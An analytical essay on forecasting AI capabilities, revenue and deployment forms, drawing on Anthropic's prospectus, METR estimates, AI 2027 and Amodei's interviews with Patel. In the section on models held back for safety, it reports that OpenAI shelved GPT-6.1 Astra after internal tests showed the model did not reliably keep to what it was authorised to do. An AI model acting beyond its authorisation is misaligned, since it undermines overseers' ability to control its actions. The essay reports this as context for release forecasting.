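| Extend the recent improvement in AI's skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic staff's reports of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the research speed-up gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only the futures that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

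The five methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement to within about a year and a half is weaker support than it looks. All of them rely on Anthropic's data, and several depend mostly on METR's estimate. If the acceleration were 1.3 times, the bottom of METR's range, 80% of the increase would be a speed-up of about 1.24 times. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, so that speed-up would not have been a surprise.

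The earliest date is also the least reliable. It comes from discarding nearly every future the model produced, and a model that so rarely produced what apparently happened is probably flawed. Lifland and colleagues accept this and list possible faults, but they don't firmly conclude which one is responsible. When they also require the model to match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the date moves later.

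Naam objects to putting dates on capabilities at all. He points out that much of Anthropic's acceleration was catching up with the leaders, and that one company's faster progress doesn't raise the industry's best score until that company is in front. *AI 2027* predicted that models would complete tasks several months long by late 2026, which he estimates is more than 100 times the length they manage on real research tasks.

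Naam recognises that a 100-fold gap is less than seven doublings. If the gap stayed constant, it would delay a forecast by 1.6 years at an 89-day doubling time and by 3.8 years at 207 days. But he thinks it is widening. In OpenAI's internal data, the 50% horizon doubled in about five months, well within the range of METR's fits, while the 80% horizon grew at a pace that would take very roughly a year and a half to double it. Naam's evidence is therefore a good reason to forecast a later date for jobs that need high reliability, but a much weaker one where a person checks the result.

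### How dated forecasts have done

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how quickly scores on hard tests would rise. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict scores on MATH, a set of competition math problems. The best model at the time scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022 and more than 50% by 2025. Google's Minerva reached 50.3% in June 2022, three years earlier than forecast.

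The same happened on the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel, which Todd joined in August 2025. His October 2026 review compares forecasts with results.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Passed in April 2026 |
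| Share of work tasks done with AI help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd's forecasts on the first two were higher than most, but he had not expected FrontierMath to reach 97% until 2030. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions, were less accurate than AI experts. METR's staff also underestimated the speed of progress. In a July note, METR (2026) guessed that AI might double the pace of Anthropic's research "in the next year or so", and METR's autumn estimate put the company close to that by October.

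In each of these errors, the forecaster expected roughly the right things at the wrong time. A forecaster whose dates are consistently too late can move them earlier, as Todd did when he switched to the faster trend at the end of 2025. Errors about the order in which abilities arrive are harder to correct, because assuming faster or slower progress overall won't fix them.

Mathematics is the clearest case. In December 2024 a survey of over 1,000 AI researchers asked when AI would solve an unsolved problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems. The median answer was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Mathematicians may need years to confirm it, but by October AI had apparently also solved hundreds of lesser open problems. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He hadn't expected AI to progress so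 quickly from hard questions with known answers to unsolved ones.

Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Anyone who thinks research mathematics is harder than office work would have expected economic effects to come before advances in mathematics. His claim that almost everyone underestimated AI is therefore well supported for tasks a program can mark, which make up most of his list, but it is much less clear for work that can't be marked automatically.

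*AI 2027* made both kinds of error. According to Todd, events have moved at 70% to 90% of the speed in the scenario, so the 18 months after its publication covered about 13 to 16 months of the story. Task lengths are even further behind. But Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI's contribution to research is five months ahead of the scenario. Stretching the scenario's calendar would correct the overall pace but make the forecast of AI's contribution to research less accurate.

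Company leaders have tended to predict capabilities too early. Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months. Amodei predicted in 2025 that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. In a February 2026 interview with Patel, he said this had come true at Anthropic and for many of its users. Yet Anthropic put the share at over 80% of merged code in May 2026, and Google DeepMind's figure that autumn was over 75%. The companies may count differently, but for the industry as a whole the forecast was at least a year too early. Amodei also stressed that writing 90% of the lines is a weak test, far short of doing 90% of a software engineer's tasks.

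In the same interview he said that overall progress had gone about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there", though he wasn't sure he would have predicted the specific direction of code. He was judging his own forecasts from memory, so this is weak evidence of skill. But the margin is believable. When effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a forecaster can misjudge the compute required by a factor of 15 and be only one year out, or by a factor of 225 and be only two years out. Few people could promise a closer estimate for an untested ability. His remark about code suggests that he misjudged the order in which abilities would arrive. That mistake would have been expensive for any AI company, because code became one of the main things customers paid for.

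## Forecasting when a capability earns money

In 2019 Sam Altman said OpenAI had never earned revenue and that he had no idea how it would. He had told investors the company would build a generally intelligent system and then ask it how to make them a return. Within a year his colleagues published their scaling laws, but these did not indicate a product or a price. By July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of \$100 billion, according to Todd.

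### From an ability to a sale

Suppose a model that checks invoices has passed its developer's test on 300 old invoices. Before it earns anything, it has to work reliably in a real firm, at a price the firm will pay. Staff have to connect it to the firm's accounting software and get approval from the security and legal departments. The developer has to decide to release the model and have enough chips to serve its customers. Each of these requirements has delayed sales of real products.

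Poor reliability delayed computer use, in which a model operates a screen as a person would. Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that reliability was one of the things blocking deployment. He recalled that Anthropic's first version scored about 15% on OSWorld, a benchmark of such tasks, and that scores rose to 65% to 70% over the next 15 months. At that level a model still fails about a third of the tasks, and few firms would trust it to handle their payments.

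Lower prices attract customers but bring in less from each sale. If prices fall fivefold in a year, usage has to grow fivefold to keep revenue level. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about \$600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. That was about a tenth of what higher usage added.

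Integration and review take longest in large companies. Amodei's example was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Start-ups adopt it many months before a large food seller does, though the program is the same. The large firm's leaders have to justify spending perhaps \$50 million and plan the rollout to 3,000 developers, and its lawyers and security staff have to agree. How a model handles data can also put customers off. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* lists data-retention problems with the Claude Fable model among the reasons Anthropic's growth slowed in summer 2026.

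In the same quarter, Anthropic was short of chips and rented \$5.0 billion of compute at short notice. Its release decisions have also limited sales. On 9 November it released one model in two versions, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, and offered Mythos only to organisations it had vetted, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

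A forecast can go wrong even if every step looks likely. If a product has to clear five hurdles and has an 80% chance of clearing each within a year, it has only a 33% chance of clearing them all in that time. This assumes the hurdles are independent, but they aren't quite, because a more reliable model also gets through a security review more easily.

### Run rates and booked revenue

Fast-growing companies often quote a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a year. Anthropic multiplies its usage fees for the last 28 days by 13 and its monthly subscriptions by 12, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026). A customer who spends an extra \$100 million on one project in those 28 days therefore adds \$1.3 billion to the run rate, even if the customer never repeats that spending.

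After a year of rapid growth, the run rate is also far above the company's revenue for that year. The table compares the round figures Amodei gave Patel with the revenue in Anthropic's prospectus, as reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026).

| Year | Run rate at the end of the year | Revenue booked in the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | \$100 million | \$41 million |
| 2024 | \$1 billion | \$386 million |
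| 2025 | \$9 billion to \$10 billion | \$4.59 billion |

Annualized run-rate and booked revenue both grew about tenfold a year, but checking a run-rate forecast against booked revenue will produce an error of a factor of two or more.

Anthropic published its prospectus in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. US rules require a prospectus to include audited annual accounts, and the last full year this one covers is 2025. The 2026 figures are unaudited, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to \$567m Q3 operating loss on \$5bn of short-term compute*. The October version ran to the end of June, and a November amendment added the third quarter. Revenue in 2026 was \$4.7 billion in the first quarter, \$11.6 billion in the second and \$17.0 billion in the third.

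Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. It may have been slower still towards the end of September, because the run rate at the end of the quarter was about \$71 billion, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps \$10B To \$81B*, only slightly above four times the third quarter's revenue, \$68 billion. By the end of October the run rate had risen to \$81 billion, a pace that would multiply it nearly fivefold in a year.

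Observers disagree about why growth slowed. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code and Anthropic's other products is nearly saturated. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with its rivals', and he expected growth to pick up after a better model came out. The October figures fit his explanation better, but one month is limited evidence.

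### Ten times the revenue for 15 points

The AI Futures Project offers a numerical bridge from capability to money. It fitted the annualised revenue of the leading AI developer to the ECI, Epoch AI's combined benchmark score, and found that revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points. If the index rises by $\Delta$ points, a run rate of $R_0$ becomes

$$R = R_0 \times 10^{\Delta/15}.$$

The table applies this to Anthropic's run rate of about \$9 billion at the end of 2025 and adds two forecasts that assume a growth rate directly. The figure of 14 points a year is Epoch AI's estimate for the period since September 2024.

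| Assumption | Run rate at the end of 2027 |
|---|---|
| Revenue grows 5 times a year | \$225 billion |
| Revenue grows 7 times a year | \$441 billion |
| ECI rises 14 points a year | about \$660 billion |
| ECI rises 15 points a year | \$900 billion |
| ECI rises 16 points a year | about \$1.2 trillion |

A difference of two points a year would be hard to detect in the benchmark data, but it almost doubles the forecast. The first two rows also come from the AI Futures Project, which expects growth to slow soon. It estimates the current rate at five to seven times a year, although its own rule implies nearly nine times when the index rises 14 points a year. The rule would have to be tenfold growth for every 18 to 21 points to give five to seven times a year from a 15-point annual rise.

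The rule has so far underestimated Anthropic's run rate. An index rising 14 points a year would have gained about 12 points in the first ten months of 2026, which implies a run rate of \$54 billion at the end of October. The actual figure was \$81 billion.

But the AI Futures Project fitted the rule to the leading developer's revenue. At the end of 2025 the leader was OpenAI, whose finance chief put its annualised revenue at over \$20 billion. If Anthropic was in front by October, the leader's revenue had grown about fourfold in ten months, when the rule predicted sixfold. So the rule's prediction looks too low or too high depending on whether the forecaster follows one company or whichever company is ahead.

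One reason not to trust a fit to a few fast-growing firms is that companies have usually already grown fast by the time they attract forecasters' attention. A developer whose models gain 15 points while its sales stay flat will soon stop being the leader, so its failure doesn't affect the fit.

The fit also can't separate capability from the passage of time. The index has gained about 15 points a year and Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year, so "tenfold for every 15 points" and "tenfold every year" describe the data equally well. They give different forecasts only if the index starts rising faster or slower, and there is little data from periods when it did. Quarterly data don't support the rule either. Under the rule, a steadily rising index implies steady revenue growth, but Anthropic's annualized growth fell from about 36-fold in the second quarter of 2026 to less than fivefold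 in the third.

The AI Futures Project acknowledges much of this. Its fit leaves out the share of compute that companies use to serve customers and the profit margin on that compute, and the project warns that revenue might not be an exponential function of the index even if both stayed constant. Revenue can't keep growing exponentially with the index for long. If Anthropic's revenue grew tenfold a year from October's \$81 billion, it would pass the output of the world economy, \$118 trillion in 2025, in just over three years.

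The rule is still useful for adjusting a revenue forecast when the pace of progress changes. If chips run short and the index slows from 15 points a year to 7, a forecaster who extends revenue by date alone will expect tenfold growth, while one who uses the rule will expect about threefold. Revenue growth probably would slow, though perhaps not by that amount.

### How revenue forecasts have done

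Revenue forecasts, like forecasts of benchmark scores, have mostly been too low. Anthropic's October 2025 plan comes from a Reuters report relayed in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Aims To Nearly Triple Its Annualized Revenue To \$26 Billion* (2025), and the other forecasts come from Todd's review.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Run rate of \$20 billion to \$26 billion in 2026 | \$81 billion by the end of October |
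| Superforecasters | \$90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic together at the end of 2026 | \$100 billion by July |
| *AI 2027* | \$38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026 | About \$71 billion, for Anthropic alone |
| Todd | \$225 billion for the leading AI companies at the end of 2026 | Not yet known |

Anthropic's forecast missed by the most, although the company had the best information. Its annualized revenue was \$19 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and \$46 billion in the second, so it probably passed the top of its planned range around the end of March. A company has reasons to give investors a plan it expects to beat, but if it orders chips based on a plan that is three or four times too low, it will have too few.

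*AI 2027* was more accurate than its factor-of-two error suggests. When revenue grows five to ten times a year, a forecast with an error of that size is three to five months late.

Todd thinks his forecast may be too high, though he expects the result to fall within his stated range. If OpenAI and Anthropic account for most of the total, their revenue would have to grow at a rate of about sevenfold a year from the end of July to reach \$225 billion by December. At fivefold a year, it would reach about \$195 billion, so his forecast could easily be too high and still be the most accurate in the table.

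The *AI 2027* scenario and Amodei's forecast about code both predicted faster progress in capabilities than occurred, yet the scenario and Anthropic's plan both underestimated revenue. Even a forecaster who had known the capabilities of 2026 in advance might have misjudged revenue by a wide margin.

### Ordering compute before the revenue arrives

Developers have to forecast revenue because they must reserve data centres a year or two before using them. In the February interview with Patel, Amodei described what would happen if Anthropic bought compute on the assumption that its revenue would keep growing tenfold a year. It would expect revenue to rise from \$10 billion to \$100 billion at the end of 2026 and \$1 trillion at the end of 2027, so it would order \$1 trillion of compute a year. If revenue then came to \$800 billion, he said, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. With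 fivefold annual growth, revenue would be \$250 billion, a quarter of the compute cost.

Patel asked why a company that expects a "country of geniuses in a data center" within a year or two doesn't buy all the compute it can. Amodei replied that he is much surer of the technology than of the revenue. He said trillions in revenue might follow a year or two after such a system exists, or perhaps as many as five. A company could forecast the capability perfectly and still go bankrupt if it ordered chips for the year the capability arrived and the revenue came a year later. His answer is to order less than the trend implies and accept that some demand may go unmet.

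In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had too little long-term capacity and paid significantly more for compute at short notice, which helped turn an operating profit of \$974 million into a loss of \$567 million. But Rijo reports that the loss also included a non-cash charge of \$2.0 billion for matching employees' donations. Without that charge, the company would have made about \$1.4 billion. Ordering too little compute was expensive but came nowhere near bankrupting the company, which supports Amodei's view that it is safer than ordering too much.

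By November Anthropic had committed to \$900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with some running to 2045. About \$451.6 billion of this falls before the end of 2030, according to NDTV Profit, an average of \$106 billion a year. That is about a third more than October's run rate and a small fraction of the trillion a year in Amodei's example. Anthropic still needs to keep growing, because it owes Google and Amazon over \$200 billion whether or not it uses their capacity. Understanding AI estimates that annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the spending.

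However, the company held about \$132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June and raised about \$79 billion by selling shares in November, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Together, these sums would cover about two years of the average commitment.

### Adoption and output

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 12 times what it had been a year earlier. The share of US firms using AI has grown far more slowly, rising from 18% to 22% over eight months, according to Census Bureau survey figures published in August 2026.

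The two are consistent because most of the revenue growth came from firms that were already customers. Anthropic reports a net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year before. If that figure covers all customers, those who were already customers a year earlier account for roughly three quarters of the third quarter's revenue. The five largest customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of the year, according to Financial Express. Revenue can therefore grow very fast without AI spreading to many more firms, and it can also fall fast if a few large customers leave. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that customers may switch to cheaper or open models, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026).

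Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service. These customers probably include other AI developers training their models on Claude's answers, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026).

In McKinsey's survey of August 2026, 40% of companies with over \$1 billion in revenue were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. That question doesn't distinguish small effects from large ones, so it would miss larger gains at firms that already had some.

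Software shows a similar gap between activity and output. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. One explanation is that writing code is only part of producing a release. If AI made coding 2.8 times as fast and everything else took as long as before, releases would rise by 30% if coding had been about 36% of the work. This model is rough, but it shows that a small rise in releases doesn't prove the extra code is worthless. It doesn't explain the lack of a matching rise in downloads, which suggests that users weren't waiting for the extra releases.

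Amodei's February estimate follows the same pattern. Models were writing most of Anthropic's code, but he put the overall speed-up at 15% to 20%, up from about 5% six months earlier.

Programmers are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. Patel mentioned a 2025 experiment in which experienced developers believed AI had made them faster when it had made them about 20% slower. A later METR study found a speed-up of 4% to 20%, according to the AI Futures Project. METR thinks this is an underestimate, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to join an experiment in which they might have to work without it. A survey showing that users are satisfied is therefore weak evidence of future revenue, although satisfied users do pay, at least for a time.

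### Slow customers or missing ability

Technology usually takes years to spread through an economy, and many people in AI companies use this to explain why capable models haven't changed the economy more. Patel told Amodei that he thinks "diffusion is cope", meaning that people use it to excuse what the models can't do.

He compares AI models with new employees. A model can read a company's whole message history in minutes, and copies of it can share what they learn. An employer who has tested one copy knows what to expect from the next, which is never true of job applicants. Hiring people is slower and riskier, yet firms pay over \$50 trillion a year in wages. He argues that if models could do the same work, firms would take them on faster than they hire people.

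Patel has also spent years trying to build tools for simple text tasks, such as picking the best clips from a transcript, and he still hires people to do those tasks. The models do a seven-out-of-ten job and don't improve with feedback as an employee would. Three years earlier, Amodei had predicted that by 2026 it would be hard to tell a model from a well-educated person in an hour's conversation. Patel thinks this came true, but he had expected a system that good to automate much of office work, and it didn't.

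Amodei agrees that the models aren't yet at the level he is aiming for. But he says slow diffusion is also real, and his best evidence is that large firms adopt the same coding tool months later than start-ups do, which a difference in ability can't explain. He says customers rarely complain about coding agents' ability to learn from feedback, because an agent can read all the code and pick up in minutes what would take a new engineer months. Patel answers that code is unusual, since few other jobs have everything a worker needs to know written down in one place.

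If revenue lags only because customers are slow to adopt the models, it should keep growing for years even if models stop improving, as lawyers approve contracts and firms rewrite old software. If it lags because the models lack a necessary ability, it should stall until a better model arrives and then jump.

Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026. Growth then slowed while its models were, on Mowshowitz's account, weaker than the competition. Legal departments can't have sped up and slowed down that much within a few months, so model quality is probably a bigger cause of such changes. But a company can also lose sales to a rival with a better model even when its own could do the work, and one company's experience isn't enough to distinguish this from a lack of ability.

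The adoption figures support Patel in one way. Start-ups and individual programmers face almost none of the delays Amodei describes, so their output should already have soared if slow procurement were the main problem. Amodei's explanation fits large firms better, because they adopt identical tools at different times. The invoice checker's developer could test which explanation applies by giving it to a few small firms with simple software and no legal department. If they stop using it within a month, the model isn't good enough. If they keep using it and large firms still don't buy it, the developer can expect those sales to come later.

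### Models held back for safety

In 2026, developers delayed, restricted or shelved several of their most capable models. Forecasters can therefore no longer safely assume, as they used to, that a company will sell a new model as soon as it is ready.

GPT-6 Astra is an example of a restricted release. In August OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework, and it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet tighter controls. It confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached that level, and two days later began releasing it to selected customers, with wider access to follow. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and only a small group of testers has the full capability. The delay between ability and sale was short for most uses, but almost nobody can buy the advanced cyber capability.

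OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due for public release in October, Reuters reported on 28 September, citing The Wall Street Journal. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. No forecast based on benchmark scores would have predicted this, since a model can score higher than its predecessor and still stay within its instructions less reliably.

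Anthropic's November release divides the market similarly, reserving Mythos 5.2 for vetted organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research. A revenue forecast for such a model needs at least two dates, and the second depends on how quickly the company can vet its customers.

If revenue depends on the newest model and would otherwise grow fivefold a year, delaying that model by three months lowers the run rate on any given date by about a third. The loss is probably smaller in practice, because companies can keep selling and improving the models they already released. For example, Anthropic's sales grew quickly in October while its finished Model 2 was still unreleased.

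Further delays are likely, but nobody can say how long they will be. In its November prospectus, Anthropic warns that it may "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, which would trigger extra safety rules, according to Rijo. When the company's shares began trading, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" over training and release and not to give in to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times. He gave no tests or deadlines that an outsider could use to predict a release date. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic won't slow its progress unless the rest of the industry does too.

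The AI Futures Project leaves out delays by forecasting what would happen if companies went as fast as is technically feasible. That is a reasonable way to estimate when a capability could arrive, but anyone who uses those dates to forecast revenue has to add the delays.

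## Forecasting the form in which models reach users

A model's deployment form is the kind of product through which it reaches users, such as a programming interface, a chatbot or an agent. Forecasters have to predict this form separately from the model's capabilities and release date. Scaling laws can't predict it, because they predict only loss, and developers can build very different products on models with the same loss.

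### One model, many products

The developer of the invoice checker could sell the same model in at least four ways. It could charge other software companies by the token for access. It could offer a chatbot into which a clerk pastes one invoice at a time, or a button inside the accounting program the firm already uses. Or it could sell an agent that works through all the invoices overnight and leaves the doubtful ones for a person. These products differ in price, customers and the consequences of a mistake, even though the model's pretraining loss is the same in all four.

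Amodei told Patel in 2023 that GPT-1 had convinced him of the value of language models because a little extra training could adapt the same text predictor to many tasks. He called this "halfway to everywhere". This flexibility is useful to developers but makes the eventual product hard to forecast.

The form in which a model reaches users depends partly on post-training. A model straight from pretraining only continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. In early 2022 OpenAI published its work on InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Ranking the two by pretraining loss would have favored the less useful product.

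Speed and cost rule out some product forms. The table is based on a hypothetical model that writes 100 tokens a second and costs \$10 per million tokens, roughly GPT-4o's figures. The answer lengths are invented.

| Use | Tokens written | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing a line of code as someone types | 30 | 0.3 seconds | \$0.0003 |
| Answering in a chat | 500 | 5 seconds | \$0.005 |
| Answering after long reasoning | 20,000 | 3 min 20 s | \$0.20 |
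| Working through a large task as an agent | 2 million | 5 h 33 min | \$20 |

Long reasoning is useless for completing a line of code, however much it raises benchmark scores, because a programmer won't wait three minutes for the result. A delay of even five hours is fine for a firm that wants its invoices checked by morning.

Agents have an advantage on tasks whose results can be checked automatically. A coding agent can run a program's tests and use the failures to revise the code, whereas an agent that books a hotel may get no signal that it chose the wrong one. Tasks with automatic checks can also be used for reinforcement learning, so agents that do them tend to improve faster.

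The software customers already use also matters, because people can use a tool inside a program they have open without forming a new habit. Competition affects timing, since a company may release a product it has doubts about if it fears that a rival will go first.

A product's form can change sales considerably even when the underlying model is the same. Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that large firms were buying Claude Code much faster than they had bought Anthropic's ordinary API, and that many were taking shortcuts in their usual purchasing process to get it. The comparison is imperfect because the models had also improved in the meantime, and Amodei was promoting his own product.

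### Pictures from before language models

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described AI systems he called oracles, which answer questions; genies, which carry out a command and then wait for the next; and sovereigns, which pursue broad goals without waiting for orders. Chatbots resemble oracles, coding agents resemble genies, and no company sells a sovereign. But Bostrom was comparing how safely people could control each kind of system, not forecasting products. Almost any AI product would fit one of his categories, so the match is weak evidence of foresight. The categories also don't correspond to separate models, because one Claude model can answer questions in a chat window and carry out commands in Claude Code.

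In a 2016 essay, the writer Gwern Branwen predicted that AI tools, which only advise people, would give way to agents, because agents don't have to wait for a person and can choose which calculation or experiment to do next. Programming has followed this path. GitHub's Copilot suggested lines of code in 2021, and by 2025 Claude Code was editing files, running the program and fixing its own errors. Branwen gave no dates, though, and didn't identify the jobs in which agents would become common first.

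In a 2019 report on "comprehensive AI services", Eric Drexler predicted many systems, each doing a bounded task, rather than one agent with its own goals. Customers do buy AI as separate services for coding, search and making images, but many of these services run on the same general model, which fits his prediction of specialised systems less well.

OpenAI's early work was a poor guide to future products. In 2019 its software beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2, and its robot hand solved a Rubik's cube. By 2021 it had closed its robotics team, citing a shortage of training data. Amodei, who worked at OpenAI during these projects, told Patel in 2023 that he had seen the same scaling patterns in Dota and robotics as in speech recognition, but that data for robots was hard to get. Scaling curves looked promising in all these fields, so they couldn't show which field would produce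 the first mass-market product. The supply of data was a better clue, and people outside OpenAI could see it too.

### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The company had finished training the underlying model, one of its GPT-3.5 series, early that year, and developers could already pay to use closely related models through its programming interface. ChatGPT added some further training for conversation and a free web page with a text box.

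Willison (2025) quotes a Forbes report that Altman and his colleagues at OpenAI shelved ChatGPT that autumn to concentrate on products for particular fields. They changed their minds in November, after those products failed to catch on inside the company and the image generator Stable Diffusion helped set off a surge of interest in AI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Forbes that none of them had been enamoured of ChatGPT or thought it was really useful.

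Many OpenAI employees didn't notice the launch of ChatGPT. Others placed bets on how many people would use it in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to an account quoted by Willison (2023). ChatGPT had a million users within five days and about 800 million regular users by November 2025.

Every guess in the pool was at least ten times too low. Nobody has said how many people took part. OpenAI's staff could see the model's loss, its benchmark scores and the product itself, so more technical information would hardly have helped them. Some of them were right about the direction. Altman wrote on launch day that language interfaces were going to be "a big deal", and John Schulman, a co-founder, expected ChatGPT to gain a following but didn't expect it to become popular with the general public.

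An outsider in mid-2022 had some reason to expect a successful chatbot. InstructGPT had shown that modest training made a model much easier to use. Chinese chatbots had 10 million active users and were bringing in \$420 million a year in 2021, according to figures that Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, added to his essay *What 2026 looks like* (2021). But there was also evidence against it. Anyone could sign up for GPT-3's programming interface from November 2021, yet GPT-3 hadn't become a household name. Two weeks before ChatGPT's launch, Meta put a science model called Galactica online and withdrew it after three days because it made up facts.

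A careful forecaster could therefore have ranked a chatbot among the most likely consumer products. To predict that ChatGPT would gain a million users in five days, the forecaster would also have had to guess that OpenAI would revive a shelved project and release it for free, and that the public would be far more enthusiastic about it than OpenAI's own staff.

The same thing happened in March 2025, when OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT. OpenAI had announced the feature ten months earlier, yet its release brought 100 million sign-ups in a week, according to *2025*, Willison's review of the year (Willison, 2025). The \$20 monthly price of ChatGPT's first paid plan was also partly an accident. The head of ChatGPT chose it in a hurry after a poll on the chat service Discord, and it hasn't changed since.

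### What sold and what didn't

The table compares the main products of these years with what their makers seem to have expected.

| Product | Year | Makers' expectation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming interface to GPT-3 | 2020 | Developers would find uses for it | A lasting business with developers |
| GitHub Copilot | 2021 | A helper inside the code editor | Widely adopted |
| ChatGPT | 2022 | A research preview | Hundreds of millions of users |
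| ChatGPT plugins | 2023 | Chatbots that use outside services | OpenAI closed them in 2024 |
| GPT Store | 2024 | A marketplace for customised chatbots | Stayed a minor feature |
| Humane AI Pin and Rabbit R1 | 2024 | AI gadgets that replace some uses of a phone | Poor reviews; Humane switched off the Pin within a year |
| o1 | 2024 | Better answers in maths, science and code | Most major developers copied the method |
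| Claude Code | 2025 | An extra item in a model announcement | Run rate of \$1 billion by December |
| ChatGPT agent | 2025 | Bookings and paperwork | Little use |
| OpenClaw | 2025 | One programmer's side project | Suddenly popular in February 2026 |

The size of a product's launch was a poor predictor of its success. OpenAI and the gadget makers promoted plugins, the GPT Store and the AI Pin heavily, while Anthropic didn't give Claude Code its own blog post. These examples don't show that quiet launches do better, because most products that launch quietly and fail never get into a table like this.

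The gadgets reached their models over the internet, as any phone could, so buyers had to carry a second device that did less than their phone. A forecaster needed no knowledge of the models to judge that the gadgets would probably fail.

Plugins are a harder case because the idea was sound but too early. Alongside them, OpenAI announced Code Interpreter, which let ChatGPT write a Python program, run it and use the result. Willison says he first saw the pattern behind today's coding agents in Code Interpreter, about two years before Claude Code. A forecaster who concluded from the failure of plugins that people didn't want chatbots to use other software would have been wrong.

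The first demonstrations of reasoning models did not show why they would succeed. Willison recalls early ones solving logic puzzles and counting the letters in "strawberry", neither of which he needed. He later decided that their real value lay in using tools, because a reasoning model can plan several steps, carry them out and change the plan when something goes wrong. This also made web search much more reliable. A forecaster who expected o1 mainly to be better at maths would have predicted its exam results well but missed the products it made possible.

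Some successful product forms didn't last. Tools that spent 15 minutes or more writing a research report were popular in early 2025. Willison says they had fallen out of fashion by the end of the year because ordinary chatbots could produce similar results much faster. A forecast of product form therefore needs to cover when a form will fall out of use as well as when it will appear.

### Code, and the agents that didn't arrive

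The clearest testimony that product form is hard to forecast comes from Amodei, who admitted to Patel that he might not have predicted the direction of code. He had worked on scaling for a decade, and much of his company's recent growth had come from code.

Code was one of the more likely products for language models, but it was less certain than it seems in hindsight. Programs are easy to test, the web is full of them, and programmers are well paid and quick to try new software. Copilot was on sale by mid-2022. But in 2022 someone could have made an equally plausible case for customer service, where companies already used chatbots and kept millions of old conversations that could serve as training data.

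Claude Code's interface was a bigger surprise than its focus on programming. It first ran in the terminal, the text window in which programmers type commands. Willison had spent 2024 building his own terminal tool for language models and had wondered whether terminals were too niche to catch on. He writes that he never expected a tool of this kind to earn anything close to \$1 billion a year. One change was that users no longer had to remember obscure commands, because the model could write them.

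Coding agents became much more useful in November 2025, after a modest improvement in the models. Willison (2026) describes this as crossing an "invisible capability line". In his talk *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* (2026), he says the agents went from often working to mostly working, which made them good enough for daily use. Errors compound over many steps, as they do in long benchmark answers. If one mistake ruins a 50-step task, an agent that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes 36% of its tasks. At 99% it finishes 61%, and at 99.5% it finishes 78%. Somewhere in that range, using the agent becomes quicker than doing the work by hand, even though the loss shows nothing unusual.

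General-purpose agents did worse in 2025 than OpenAI's leaders had suggested. In January, Altman wrote that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's product chief, said ChatGPT would start doing real-world tasks such as filling out paperwork and booking hotels. Newport writes in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* that none of this happened. In one of his examples, ChatGPT agent tried for 14 minutes to choose an item from a drop-down menu and failed.

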